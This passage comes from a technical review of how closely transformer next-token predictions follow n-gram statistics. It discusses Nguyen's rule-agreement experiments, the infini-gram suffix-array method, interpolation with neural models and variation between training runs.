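The trivial rule set may also do much better on distance than the example of evenly divided probabilities suggests. Its average distance is 1 minus the average probability of the transformer's top token. If the transformer is well calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time, this average probability equals the transformer's top-1 accuracy. The resulting estimates are as follows.

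| Rules | Distance on TinyStories | Distance on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One rule per vocabulary token (estimate) | 0.304 | 0.451 |
| Suffix set, M = 7 | 0.381 | 0.483 |
| Subgram set, M = 7 | 0.335 | 0.440 |
| Full set, M = 7 | 0.274 | 0.388 |

If the estimates are roughly right, the full set is only moderately closer to the transformer than rules that ignore the context, and the suffix set is further away. This is because the transformer is often nearly certain of the next token, especially in simple stories, and a one-token rule fits well in those cases. The estimates assume that the transformer's probabilities are calibrated. This is plausible because cross-entropy training pushes models toward calibration, but it may not hold exactly for these models.

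The n-gram rules have the advantage of being far fewer. The full set offers at most 610 candidates, many of which have no match or make nearly the same prediction, and the context determines what each one predicts. A fairer comparison would be with 610 one-token rules, one for each of the 610 most common tokens. These might still be a strong baseline on TinyStories, where a small number of common words and punctuation marks make up most of the text.

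### How much luck can add

A hypothetical example shows how choosing among rules can both raise agreement and lower distance. Suppose the transformer gives one token a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest equally among nine others. Each rule has a single match, so it puts all its probability on one token. That token is picked at random from the ten, so the rules contain no information about which token the transformer prefers.

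A rule that predicts the transformer's top token by chance is at a distance of 0.6, and any other rule is at a distance of about 0.93. The best-fitting rule therefore agrees with the transformer whenever at least one rule predicts its top token. With k independent rules, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9^k.

| Number of rules | Top-1 agreement of the best-fitting rule | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
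| 1 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 8 | 57% | 0.74 |
| 16 | 81% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 97% | 0.61 |

Luck adds less to the agreement rate when the rules are real, because many of them give effectively the same prediction. Real rules also contain information about which tokens tend to come next. We can't determine from the calculation how much of the 78% is luck, but several controls could measure it.

One check is to shuffle the contexts. A researcher would take the transformer's prediction after "Roxy loved to", build the candidate rules from a context in another story, and choose the best-fitting rule as before. Any remaining agreement would come from the freedom to choose among the rules and from tokens that are common everywhere. A stricter version would use only replacement contexts that also end in "to", so that most of the candidate rules would at least predict verbs.

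One can also choose the rule without seeing the transformer's prediction. The backoff rule is the simplest way to do this. A better procedure might use the longest match with at least 20 occurrences, or train a small classifier to pick a template from the context and the counts. The agreement rate of such a procedure would measure how well someone could predict the transformer's output in advance.

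Held-out selection could partly control for lucky matches by choosing the rule using one training run and measuring its agreement with a second run that saw the same data in a different order. This would expose a rule that matched a quirk of the first run by luck, but not one that matched a prediction both runs share by luck, so it would catch less than shuffling. A stricter version would use half of the stories to learn which template to use in which kind of context, then test those choices on the other half.

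Nguyen's agreement tables include only one of these controls, the backoff rule. They therefore don't show how much of his headline rates is due to chance, and that share could be large.

### Larger models agree about as often

Nguyen also trained models of three sizes on each dataset, all for one epoch because the largest model showed signs of overfitting on TinyStories after around four. This table gives the agreement and distance for the full set at M = 7, with rules chosen by variational distance.

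| Text | Weights | Loss on held-out text | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 agreement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 160 million | 1.43 | 63.2% | 77.9% | 0.275 |
| | 420 million | 1.28 | 65.9% | 77.9% | 0.274 |
| | 1.4 billion | 1.22 | 66.9% | 78.2% | 0.274 |
| Wikipedia | 160 million | 2.63 | 50.0% | 63.8% | 0.397 |
| | 420 million | 2.43 | 52.3% | 64.3% | 0.391 |
| | 1.4 billion | 2.26 | 54.9% | 65.0% | 0.388 |

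The largest model is more accurate than the smallest by 3.7 points on TinyStories and 4.9 points on Wikipedia, but their agreement rates differ by only 0.3 and 1.2 points, respectively. When rules were chosen by L∞ distance, agreement fell slightly as model size increased, from 79.6% to 79.3% on TinyStories and from 67.8% to 67.7% on Wikipedia.

With short rules, the larger models' predictions are slightly further from the counts. At M = 1, the average variational distance rises from 0.692 to 0.718 on TinyStories and from 0.737 to 0.768 on Wikipedia as the models grow. This would make sense if larger models relied more on longer patterns, which only the longer rules can capture. But with 610 candidate rules to choose from, the best match may be similarly close even for models that make their predictions in quite different ways.

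On TinyStories, the largest model is also more confident than the smallest, giving the correct token an average probability of 0.561 compared with 0.515. Rules with few matches fit confident predictions better, so this difference could hide a move away from n-gram statistics. The largest model also has only about nine times as many weights as the smallest, so the flat trend is weak evidence about much larger models.

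No published study seems to have replicated these agreement rates on other models. The closest later studies use fixed combinations of statistics and find that larger models move away from simple counts.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 short English sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", that people had completed in an earlier experiment. They ranked the possible completions by their scores under a single 5-gram model with backoff and compared this ranking with those from Pythia, a family of transformers of different sizes trained on the same text. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. The 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia rather than Pythia's training text, so the correlations probably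 understate the similarity. But the same counts were used for every model, so a poor match between the two texts can't easily explain why the correlation falls as the models get larger.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* comes closer to a test with held-out selection. For each model at each stage of training, the study fitted one linear formula that predicts a word's log-probability from its overall frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. The formula's weights are the same for every word, so the rule can't be chosen to suit each position. The study fitted the formula on 77,999 words and checked it on 39,474 others, and the fit was almost the same on both. Except very early in training, the formula explained at least half of the variation in log-probability for every model, including Pythia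 models with up to 12 billion weights.

The fit at the end of training was worst for the largest Pythia models, which agrees with the decline that Jacobs and Grobol found. One can't convert the explained variation into an agreement rate, because the study measured only the probability of the word that occurred, not which word the model ranked first. Its formula also includes similarity in meaning, which exact n-gram matches do not capture. Still, the study is better evidence than free selection that simple statistics account for a substantial part of model behavior, because a formula with a few fixed weights is unlikely to fit individual predictions by chance.

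## Using the longest match in the training text as a single rule

Fixing a single rule in advance avoids having to choose among hundreds of candidates. One such rule, the ∞-gram ("infinity-gram") model of Liu and colleagues, finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the context that occurs anywhere in a corpus and predicts the next token from what followed that run. This is Nguyen's backoff rule without the limit of seven tokens. Liu and colleagues wanted a better predictor and a tool for analyzing text, so most of their results compare the rule's predictions with text rather than with a transformer's probabilities.

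If the longest match has k tokens, the effective n is k + 1, because an n-gram includes the predicted token. The effective n therefore varies by position. An estimate is sparse if the same token follows every occurrence of the match, which gives that token a probability of 1. This is always the case when the match occurs only once, but it can also happen when the match occurs a thousand times.

### Finding the longest match with a suffix array

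A table of counts for every n would be too large to store. Liu and colleagues indexed five trillion tokens of text, which contain at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams. They instead store the text with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Their toy example is the string "aabaca", with each letter as a token and positions numbered from 0.

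| Rank | Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca |
| 3 | 1 | abaca |
| 4 | 3 | aca |
| 5 | 2 | baca |
| 6 | 4 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Sorting puts all occurrences of a pattern next to each other. The first four rows begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times. The letters "a", "b" and "c" each follow it once, and the remaining occurrence is at the end of the string.

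For the context "cba", no row begins with all three letters, so the rule drops the oldest letter, leaving "ba". One row begins with "ba", and the next letter there is "c", so the ∞-gram model gives "c" a probability of 1. The effective n is 3 and the estimate is sparse. A bigram model would use only the final "a" and rank "a", "b" and "c" equally.

The search checks the middle entry of the list, discards the half that can't contain the pattern, and repeats. With 1.4 trillion entries, it takes about 41 steps to find the first match and about as many to find the last. The difference between their positions in the list gives the count. If a run of tokens occurs in the corpus, every shorter ending of it does too, so the program can find the longest match by trying longer and longer runs until one fails and then narrowing down the exact length.

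The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens. That is a little over a third of what a 5-gram table alone would take. Counting an n-gram takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even if it is 1,000 tokens long. However, the method is only fast for unbroken runs of tokens, because the matches for a pattern with a wildcard, such as "found * hill", are scattered among all the entries that begin with "found". A suffix array would therefore not make Nguyen's full rule set fast to compute.

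### Predicting human text

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on the validation set of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They took 50 documents from each of its domains, cut each to 1,024 tokens, and counted matches in the Pile's 360-billion-token training set.

A rule that looks for the longest match will reproduce any test document it finds in the training set, so copies of the test documents had to be removed first. Deleting every training document with at least 80% of its 13-grams in the evaluation text removed 1.3 million of 211 million documents.

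Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the rule gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5, because finding the top-ranked token takes longer. A token with more than half the probability always ranks first, so this rate is a lower bound on top-1 accuracy. They say the gap is small. The rate, which they call "agreement", measures accuracy on human-written text and doesn't involve a transformer.

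| Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|
| 5-gram model, all tokens | 29% |
| ∞-gram model, all tokens | 47% |
| ∞-gram model, effective n of 16 or more | above 75% |
| ∞-gram model, sparse estimates | 75% |
| ∞-gram model, sparse estimates with effective n of 14 or more | above 80% |

The median effective n is 7, so the typical match is six tokens long. The rule is good at completing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "Tr". It is poor at predicting the first token of a name, which usually depends on what the passage is about.

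Sparse estimates cover more than half of all tokens. Since they are right 75% of the time and the overall rate is 47%, the other estimates can be right at most about 19% of the time. The 0.5 criterion probably explains part of this low figure, because a rule that gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 and every other token less counts as wrong. The criterion probably also lowers the 5-gram model's score more than the ∞-gram model's, since shorter contexts have more varied continuations. The difference in top-1 accuracy may therefore be smaller than 18 points.

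Some copied text probably remained in Liu and colleagues' data after filtering. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, examined 500 validation documents from the Pile without filtering the training set. A quarter of the documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training set. The longest match averaged 29.9 tokens, compared with 4.7 for Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. In Liu and colleagues' filtered data, the average was still about 8 tokens. Differences in the tokenizer and mix of documents could explain some of the gap, but the filter also keeps training documents in which a copied passage is only a small part of the text. The high accuracy for long matches may partly reflect how often people reuse licenses, quotations and standard phrases.

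### Predicting text that models generate

Liu and colleagues also had transformers continue each document from its first 50 tokens and checked how often the ∞-gram model predicted the generated tokens. They used Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion weights, and the smaller GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which have 125 million to 6.7 billion.

Predicting the text a model generates is a different test from predicting human text or, as in Nguyen's comparison, matching the model's probabilities. Suppose the rule predicts "play" after "Roxy loved to", and the transformer also ranks "play" first, with a probability of 0.5. The story continues with "climb", so the rule is wrong about the human text. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the model's top token, the model outputs "play" and the rule is right. If the model samples its next token from its distribution, the rule is right half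 the time. The variational distance between the rule and the model also depends on the probabilities of "climb", "eat" and every other token.

Under greedy decoding, the share of generated tokens that the rule predicts is a lower bound on its top-1 agreement with the model, but only for contexts that the model mostly wrote itself. Such contexts may be more predictable than human text.

Text generated with greedy decoding had longer matches in the training text than human text did. Liu and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding may lead models to reproduce too much memorized text. More random decoding shortened the matches and made the rule's predictions correct less often. Some of this drop would occur even if the rule and the model ranked the same token first, because a random draw sometimes picks a different token. Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, gave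 match lengths closest to those of human text.

Larger models produced slightly longer matches under greedy decoding, and the rule predicted their text slightly more often. The rule predicted GPT-Neo and GPT-J better than Llama-2, probably because those two models were trained on the Pile. Llama-2's training text is not public, so its results measure how well the Pile predicts its output rather than how closely it follows its own training text.

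The increase with size is compatible with Jacobs and Grobol's finding that the rankings of larger Pythia models correlate less with those of a 5-gram model, because a larger model can rely less on the last four tokens and still reproduce more long passages. They also found a weaker correlation in models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, so repeated text seems to account for some of the similarity to n-gram statistics.

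In human text, the rule becomes more accurate as the match gets longer, but in text generated by greedy decoding, its accuracy rises and falls repeatedly. For the smallest Llama-2 model, it drops sharply at effective n of 20, 24, 28 and 32. Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 10^-99 for this pattern. They suspect that it comes from how the transformer represents token positions, but they did not test this. The p-value also overstates the evidence, because the test assumes that tokens are independent. Within a copied passage, the effective n increases by one with each token, and greedy text often repeats itself, so a few repeated passages could affect many tokens in a regular pattern.

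Merrill and colleagues measured copying more directly in the Pythia models. They used an index that finds the longest match even faster than a suffix array but takes about four times as much space. Their measure, n-novelty, is the share of n-grams in a text that never occur in the training text. They compared text that the 12-billion-weight Pythia model generated by ordinary random sampling with text that people wrote after the Pile was compiled.

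| Length of n-gram | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model produced more new word pairs than people did, but it also copied more long passages. Many of these were boilerplate, such as the opening of a software license that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. The average longest match rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest. Greedy decoding lowered the share of new 10-grams to 69%.

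In random sampling, 93% of the 10-grams the transformer generated did not appear in the training text. It therefore can't be choosing most of its tokens by continuing long matches, so the longest-match rule has to approximate most of its predictions from short matches. The share of new 10-grams doesn't measure how good that approximation is, because a new 10-gram can consist entirely of 5-grams that appear in the training text.

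### Why the longest match can be a poor guide

The rule always uses the longest match, however rarely it occurs in the training text. Suppose "Her uncle walked past the" occurs once in the corpus, followed by "bakery", while "walked past the" occurs 900 times with many different continuations. The ∞-gram model gives "bakery" a probability of 1. If a transformer gives it 0.02, the variational distance between the two predictions is 0.98. A prediction based on the shorter match would almost certainly be closer to the transformer's.

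This may be why Nguyen's backoff rule stops improving on Wikipedia after about four tokens of context. Liu and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, since they found that the number of times the longest match occurs has little effect on accuracy. Match length could explain the difference. A match of 16 tokens is often part of a fixed text, so a single earlier occurrence is a good guide to what comes next, while a match of five or six tokens can easily be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues' corpus is also about 80 times as large as Nguyen's Wikipedia data. Nobody seems to have tested which factor matters more.

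A rule can also predict the next token accurately and still describe a transformer's distribution poorly. Sparse estimates put all their probability on one token but are right only 75% of the time. Even a calibrated transformer that always ranked the same token first would therefore be at an average distance of 0.25 from them.

### Mixing the rule with a neural model

Liu and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model by interpolation:

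P(t | C) = λ P∞(t | C) + (1 − λ) P_neural(t | C).

They used one weight λ for sparse estimates and another for the rest, and tuned both on the Pile's validation set. The table gives test-set perplexities when the matches come from the Pile. The last column shows the share of the gap to a perfect perplexity of 1 that the combination closed. The Llama-2 models use a different tokenizer, so their perplexities are not comparable with the others.

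| Model | Alone | With ∞-gram | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million weights | 22.86 | 13.58 | 42% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 14.08 | 10.79 | 25% |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 5.83 | 5.06 | 16% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 12% |

Adding another 1.4 trillion tokens to the corpus further lowered the perplexity of the largest Llama-2 model, to 3.95. GPT-Neo and GPT-J improved even though they had already trained on the Pile, so they had evidently not learned everything that a search of the same text can find.

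A gain suggests that the two models make different mistakes, because the mixture gains most where the rule is right about tokens to which the neural model gave low probability. Suppose λ is 0.1. When the rule gives the correct token zero probability, the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. When the rule gives it a probability of 1 and the neural model gave it 0.9, the loss falls by only 0.011. But if the neural model gave it 0.01, the mixture gives it 0.109 and the loss falls by 2.39, enough to offset 22 misses.

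In principle, a neural model could also gain if it ranked the right tokens first but was not confident enough in them. Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence that the two models make different mistakes. Among tokens to which Llama-2 gave very low probabilities, the ∞-gram model still predicted more than 20% correctly, and it predicted about half correctly where its own estimates were sparse.

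The perplexity gain from mixing the ∞-gram model with the transformer is evidence against the ∞-gram model as an approximation of the transformer. If the rule reproduced the transformer's distribution exactly, the mixture would be identical to the transformer and perplexity would not change. The larger the gain, the more the rule must differ from the transformer.

The gains were much smaller on new text. On Wikipedia articles written between April and August 2023, after the corpus was collected, simple interpolation closed 0% to 6% of the gap for the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 model. On the Pile's test set, it closed 15% with the Pile alone and 23% with the larger corpus. Wikipedia is only one kind of text, but leftover copies of test text in the corpus are an obvious possible reason for the difference.

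Liu and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to set λ for each token from the length and count of each matching run. This raised the gains on new articles to between 3% and 20%. The classifier uses only the context and the counts, so the result suggests that these partly predict when a long match is reliable.

Lower perplexity did not lead to better writing. In preliminary experiments, the ∞-gram model sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, and the combined model went off topic.

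### Tracing outputs and adding counts to the input

Later systems use the same kind of index to trace a model's finished output to its training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens for passages that match part of a response word for word, and shows the user the source documents for the longest and most unusual matches. Tracing an average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool's developers warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the response.

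Exact matching also misses text that differs slightly from the training text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes preliminary experiments that used *OLMoTrace* to look for the sources of code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a competing method because every new name broke up the match. The researchers left *OLMoTrace* out of their final comparison.

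Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made much larger collections searchable with *Infini-gram mini*. Their index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and recovers the rest from a compressed rearrangement of the text. It is 44% the size of the text, while they estimate that the original suffix-array index is about six times the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for short strings and 25 seconds for strings of 1,000 characters. The index can count strings and retrieve documents but doesn't directly provide next-token distributions, so researchers still use the original index for these. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), for example, uses it to compute distributions from the Pile for a study of the Pythia models.

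In *The Count*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) give the transformer n-gram counts as an input. Their method, COUNT, uses a table built from n-grams of up to six tokens in the training text. At each position, it looks up matching runs of different lengths and takes the eight most frequent next tokens for each. It then averages these tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by how often the tokens followed, and adds the result to the current token's embedding. Later layers can use or override this information.

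COUNT is much more conservative than the ∞-gram model. It combines several match lengths instead of relying on the longest, and its 797-gigabyte main table includes only runs that occur at least 265 times.

Magnusson and colleagues trained models with between 60 million and 1 billion weights. Ordinary transformers needed 46% to 89% more computation to reach the same loss on held-out text. On a set of 74 tasks, the saving was smaller and more variable, at 6% to 56%. Mixing the same counts into the output, as Liu and colleagues had done, helped less. This may be because a transformer can learn when to ignore a misleading count in its input, which a fixed mixture can't do.

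The savings from supplying n-gram counts separately suggest that small transformers either need a lot of training to learn these counts or never learn many of them. Much larger models may benefit less from separate counts, because they can store more of this information in their weights.

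## Which predictions follow a rule: frequency and variation between training runs

Training pushes a transformer toward the n-gram counts for contexts that recur often, so rules should describe its predictions best after frequent contexts. Nguyen found that they usually do, but that frequency is only a rough guide. A prediction's variation between training runs of the same model on the same data in different orders is usually a better guide. It also helps separate the rare contexts that rules describe well from those they hardly describe at all.

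### Five runs and 6,000 contexts

Nguyen trained the 160-million-weight model on TinyStories five times, changing only the order of the data. For any context, the five models give five next-token distributions, which form ten pairs. The variation between runs is the average variational distance over these pairs:

V = average of d(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all pairs of different runs i and j.

If three models predicted "slept" with certainty and two predicted "ran" with certainty, six of the ten pairs would be at distance 1 and the other four at distance 0, so V would be 0.6. This is about as high as V gets in the experiment.

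He took about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training text. Most seven-token sequences occur only once or a few times, so he grouped the contexts by count on a logarithmic scale, from one to about a million, and sampled from each group. He then compared the models' predictions with those of two rules. The full-context rule uses all seven tokens, which makes it an ordinary 8-gram model. The other is the best-fitting of the eight rules in the suffix set. In this experiment he chose one rule per context for all five models, the one with the smallest average distance from their predictions, so a quirk of a single training run had less influence on the choice.

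For the most frequent contexts, the full-context rule's predictions are close to the models' predictions. At all lower counts, the distance between them varies widely. Among contexts that occur only once, some model predictions nearly match the rule and others share almost no probability with it. A linear fit to the logarithm of count explains 35% of the variance in distance. Using variation between training runs instead of count raises this to 52%.

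How often a context occurs is only weakly related to how much its predictions vary between training runs, with an R² of 0.11. The five models' predictions sometimes differ for common contexts and are similar for rare ones.

### Falling back to shorter matches

Some contexts have low variation between runs but a large distance from the full-context rule. In these contexts, the five models evidently learned nearly the same prediction from the data, but it differs from the one given by the full seven-token count. When Nguyen replaced the full-context rule with the best-fitting suffix rule, far fewer of these outliers remained, and the R² between distance and variation rose from 0.52 to 0.74.

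Adding more rules to choose from can never increase the distances, but it did not have to make the relationship closer. The distances could have fallen equally everywhere, or mostly where the models disagreed.

Nguyen interprets the change as transformers performing backoff. Strict backoff shortens the context only when the full context never occurs in the training text, but all the sampled contexts occur there at least once. The models behave more like a predictor that also shortens the context when the longer match is too rare to be reliable.

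In the story about Roxy the rhinoceros, for example, the best-fitting suffix rule drops her name and uses only "loved to". A strict backoff rule would use "oxy loved to" (with the second half of her name) or an even longer match, although "oxy loved to" is far less common than "loved to". It must occur between one and four times in the training text, because "oxy loved" has four matches there and "to" is their most common continuation.

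### Why low variation is necessary but not sufficient

A single rule can't be close to five models that are far from each other. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two models is at most the sum of their distances from any rule r:

d(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≤ d(pᵢ, r) + d(pⱼ, r).

Averaging over all pairs gives V ≤ 2D, where D is the rule's average distance from the models. So D is at least V/2. In the example with "slept" and "ran", V is 0.6, and no rule of any kind could have an average distance below 0.3. (The best achievable is 0.4, by a rule that is certain of "slept".)

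The inequality applies only to a rule that stays the same across runs. Nguyen's agreement rates use rules chosen for one model at a time. When rules are chosen this way, one rule could fit the three "slept" models perfectly and another could fit the two "ran" models, despite the high variation.

Part of the correlation in the experiment is therefore mathematically guaranteed, because contexts with high variation must have a fairly large distance whatever the transformers have learned. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the fitted line rises by 1.47 units of distance per unit of variation and the inequality requires only 0.5. Contexts with low variation are more informative, because the inequality allows their distances to be anywhere from almost 0 to 1.

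Nguyen found that these distances are mostly small in practice, but this is only a tendency in the data. Five models could easily agree on a prediction that no n-gram rule reproduces. A likely example is the name "Roxy" after "One day,". Four more runs would probably also predict it because it appeared earlier in the story, so the variation would be low, but the rules cannot predict the name.

The experiment could not have found such cases because the models received only the seven tokens as input. In running text, where a transformer can use hundreds of tokens, low variation may be a less reliable sign that a rule will fit. The five runs also seem to have started from the same weights, since only the data order differed. With different starting weights, the runs might have disagreed in some contexts that look stable here.

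Nguyen suggests treating predictions that vary a lot between training runs as noise and looking for statistical explanations of the others. This criterion is limited in practice because it indicates how well some rule will fit but not which one, and because it requires several training runs, which few developers would pay for with a large model.

Measuring fluctuations within a single training run might substitute for comparing several runs, which takes more compute. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models with 124 million weights each and tracked the probability each model assigned to a million tokens of unseen text. Tokens whose probability was still fluctuating in the last quarter of training tended to be the ones on which the runs differed, with a correlation of 0.57. Their measure of difference compares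 the runs over all of training, so the correlation with differences between the finished models could be higher or lower.

### Easy tokens as an alternative explanation

The link between low variation and a close rule may exist simply because some tokens are easy to predict. "Time" almost always follows "Once upon a". If each of five models gives "time" a probability of at least 0.99, the variation between them can't exceed 0.01. A rule that gives "time" a probability of 1 is also within 0.01 of every model. Any competent predictors would agree on such text, whether or not they relied on n-grams.

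*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that, by the end of training, runs agreed closely on tokens that were very easy for the model to predict. The paper compares Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using five random seeds for each size and 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set. It measures disagreement by KL divergence, which is always finite here because both distributions come from transformers. Once the model gave the correct token a probability below about one half, further difficulty had little effect on disagreement.

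The list of tokens with the most agreement includes "ptions", "ied" and "oration", which finish words that the preceding tokens have largely determined. The divergence was 0.013 for "ptions" and 2.87 for "LEY", the token with the least agreement on the list.

Chang and colleagues found a looser connection, with a correlation of 0.45 between how hard a token was to predict and how much the runs differed on it. Later pieces of words were easy to predict on average, but the runs differed more on them than on whole words. This may be because, under their measure, two runs differ if they learn a word ending at different times, even if they end up with the same prediction. Word pieces also appear at both ends of Fehlauer and colleagues' list.

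One could test this explanation by repeating the analysis only on contexts where the models' top token has a probability below one half. Nguyen does not report such a test. If the relationship held there, it would be much better evidence that stable predictions follow n-gram statistics. Without this test, we can't rule out that easy tokens account for a large part of the correlation.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of different training runs agreed more on frequent tokens and function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than on rare tokens and content words. On rare tokens, the models' predictions differed even more after training than before it, when every model spread its probability almost evenly across tokens. A single rule therefore probably can't describe the predictions of several runs well when the next word is rare.

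Frequency still leaves most of the variation unexplained. In Chang and colleagues' data, the frequency of the correct token accounted for 19.5% of the differences in variation between runs, and its 5-gram probability added 4.2 percentage points. Four more predictors, including context length and part of speech, brought the total to 28.1%. The average frequency of the words in the context added only 1.2 points, but Nguyen used a different measure, the count of the exact context.

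### Other contexts

Nguyen repeated the analysis on three other sets of contexts, again with five runs of the 160-million-weight model. The table gives the R² for each relationship.

| Contexts | Number | Full-context rule: distance vs count | Full-context rule: distance vs variation | Best-fitting rule: distance vs variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, seven tokens | about 6,000 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
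| Wikipedia, six tokens | about 6,800 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TinyStories, two-token story openings | 691 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| TinyStories, single tokens | about 22,800 | 0.65 | 0.60 | (same rule) |

The Wikipedia results are very similar to those for TinyStories, so the pattern doesn't depend on the simple language of children's stories. But they come from a small model, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a large one.

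A story opening consists of the start marker and the first token of a story. TinyStories has only 691 distinct openings, so sampling was unnecessary. Openings allow a fairer comparison between the transformer and the trigram rule because nothing precedes them, even in training, so both learn from the same information. The trigram rule uses both tokens of the opening, the bigram rule uses only the first story token, and a third rule uses only the start marker. For many openings where the trigram rule describes the transformer's prediction badly, one of the other two rules comes close to it.

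For the openings, Nguyen also tried to predict the distance to the best-fitting rule from the count of the whole opening or of its last token, whichever was larger. This gave an R² of only 0.26, compared with 0.84 for variation between runs. He concludes that a frequent subcontext isn't enough to make a prediction follow a rule. But the last token occurs at least as often as any opening that contains it, so the larger count is always the last token's, and the opening's own count is never used. That count alone gives an R² of 0.58 for the trigram rule. A better combination of the two counts might come closer to 0.84.

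Single-token contexts are the exception. The bigram rule is the only candidate for them, and count predicts its distance from the models slightly better than variation does. This makes sense if much of variation's advantage elsewhere comes from contexts in which the models rely on something other than the full context, since a single token gives them almost nothing else to use.

### How longer contexts dilute bigram statistics

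Even for common tokens, training puts little direct pressure on a transformer to learn the bigram distribution, because the model almost never has to predict the next token from one token alone. In a 2,048-token training sequence from TinyStories, only the first token and the start markers of later stories have no usable context before them. The dataset has about 234,000 such sequences, so it provides about that many examples of predicting from a single token in the middle of a story, while the bigram rule uses all 480 million tokens.

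The bigram distribution for "dog" is an average over everything that comes before "dog" in the training text. A transformer can predict well after "the tired dog" and "a big dog" without giving exactly this average when "dog" is its whole input, and the mismatch would hardly affect its training loss.

Nguyen measured the effect by training a second model in which each token could attend only to itself. Such a model does best on its training text by reproducing the bigram counts. He gave each of the roughly 22,800 different tokens in TinyStories to both models as a one-token context and compared their predictions with the bigram rule. Both models were closer to the rule for more frequent tokens, but the second was much closer overall. He treats the gap between the models as a measure of how much the surrounding context dilutes the learning of bigram statistics.

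Dilution probably also increases the distances in the experiments with six and seven tokens, because those contexts usually had more text before them in training. A poor match there doesn't necessarily mean the transformer ignores the counts when it has its normal input.

For rare tokens, even the predictions of the model trained on single tokens stayed far from the bigram rule. Nguyen attributes this to a failure of optimization that better training methods might fix. Dilution can't explain it, because that model never had any other context. A closer match to the rule would lower the training loss, but it wouldn't necessarily improve predictions on new text, because counts for rare tokens are unreliable.

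## How agreement changes during training

A transformer starts training with random weights, and no rule describes its first predictions well. Its predictions then begin to resemble counts of single tokens, then of pairs, and then of longer runs. After each stage, the predictions move away from the simpler counts. Nguyen found this pattern with his rule sets, and other researchers found much the same order with different models and measures. It is less clear whether a transformer stops using the simpler counts or adds longer context to them.

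### Nguyen's training curves

Nguyen repeated his matching procedure on checkpoints of the 160-million-weight model, which are copies of its weights saved at intervals during training. The model made four passes through TinyStories, which took roughly 7,300 training steps. Each step updated the weights using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

The rules used counts from the whole training text and stayed the same throughout, so any change in the distance to a given rule came from the model. At each checkpoint, Nguyen chose the best-fitting rule again for every position. He drew a separate curve for each maximum context length M.

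Early in training, the distance falls for every M. Later it rises again for rule sets with up to four tokens of context, but with six or seven tokens it keeps falling until training ends. Five tokens is borderline. The curves look similar for all three rule sets.

Nguyen doesn't give numbers for these curves, but he reports results for two finished models of the same size, one trained for a single epoch and one for four. This table compares them using the full rule set.

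| | M = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, one epoch | 0.692 | 0.545 | 0.460 | 0.398 | 0.347 | 0.306 | 0.275 |
| Distance, four epochs | 0.738 | 0.597 | 0.507 | 0.434 | 0.370 | 0.316 | 0.274 |
| Top-1 agreement, one epoch | 31.4% | 47.1% | 56.7% | 64.3% | 69.8% | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| Top-1 agreement, four epochs | 30.0% | 44.8% | 54.3% | 62.4% | 68.8% | 74.0% | 78.0% |

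The model trained for longer is further from the short rules than the one-epoch model, by about 0.05 for M up to 3, and equally close to the rules with seven tokens. At M = 6 it is slightly further away, even though the distance keeps falling within a single run. The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, may explain this. It shrinks toward the end of each run, so the one-epoch model had already settled, while a checkpoint taken after one epoch of the longer run had not.

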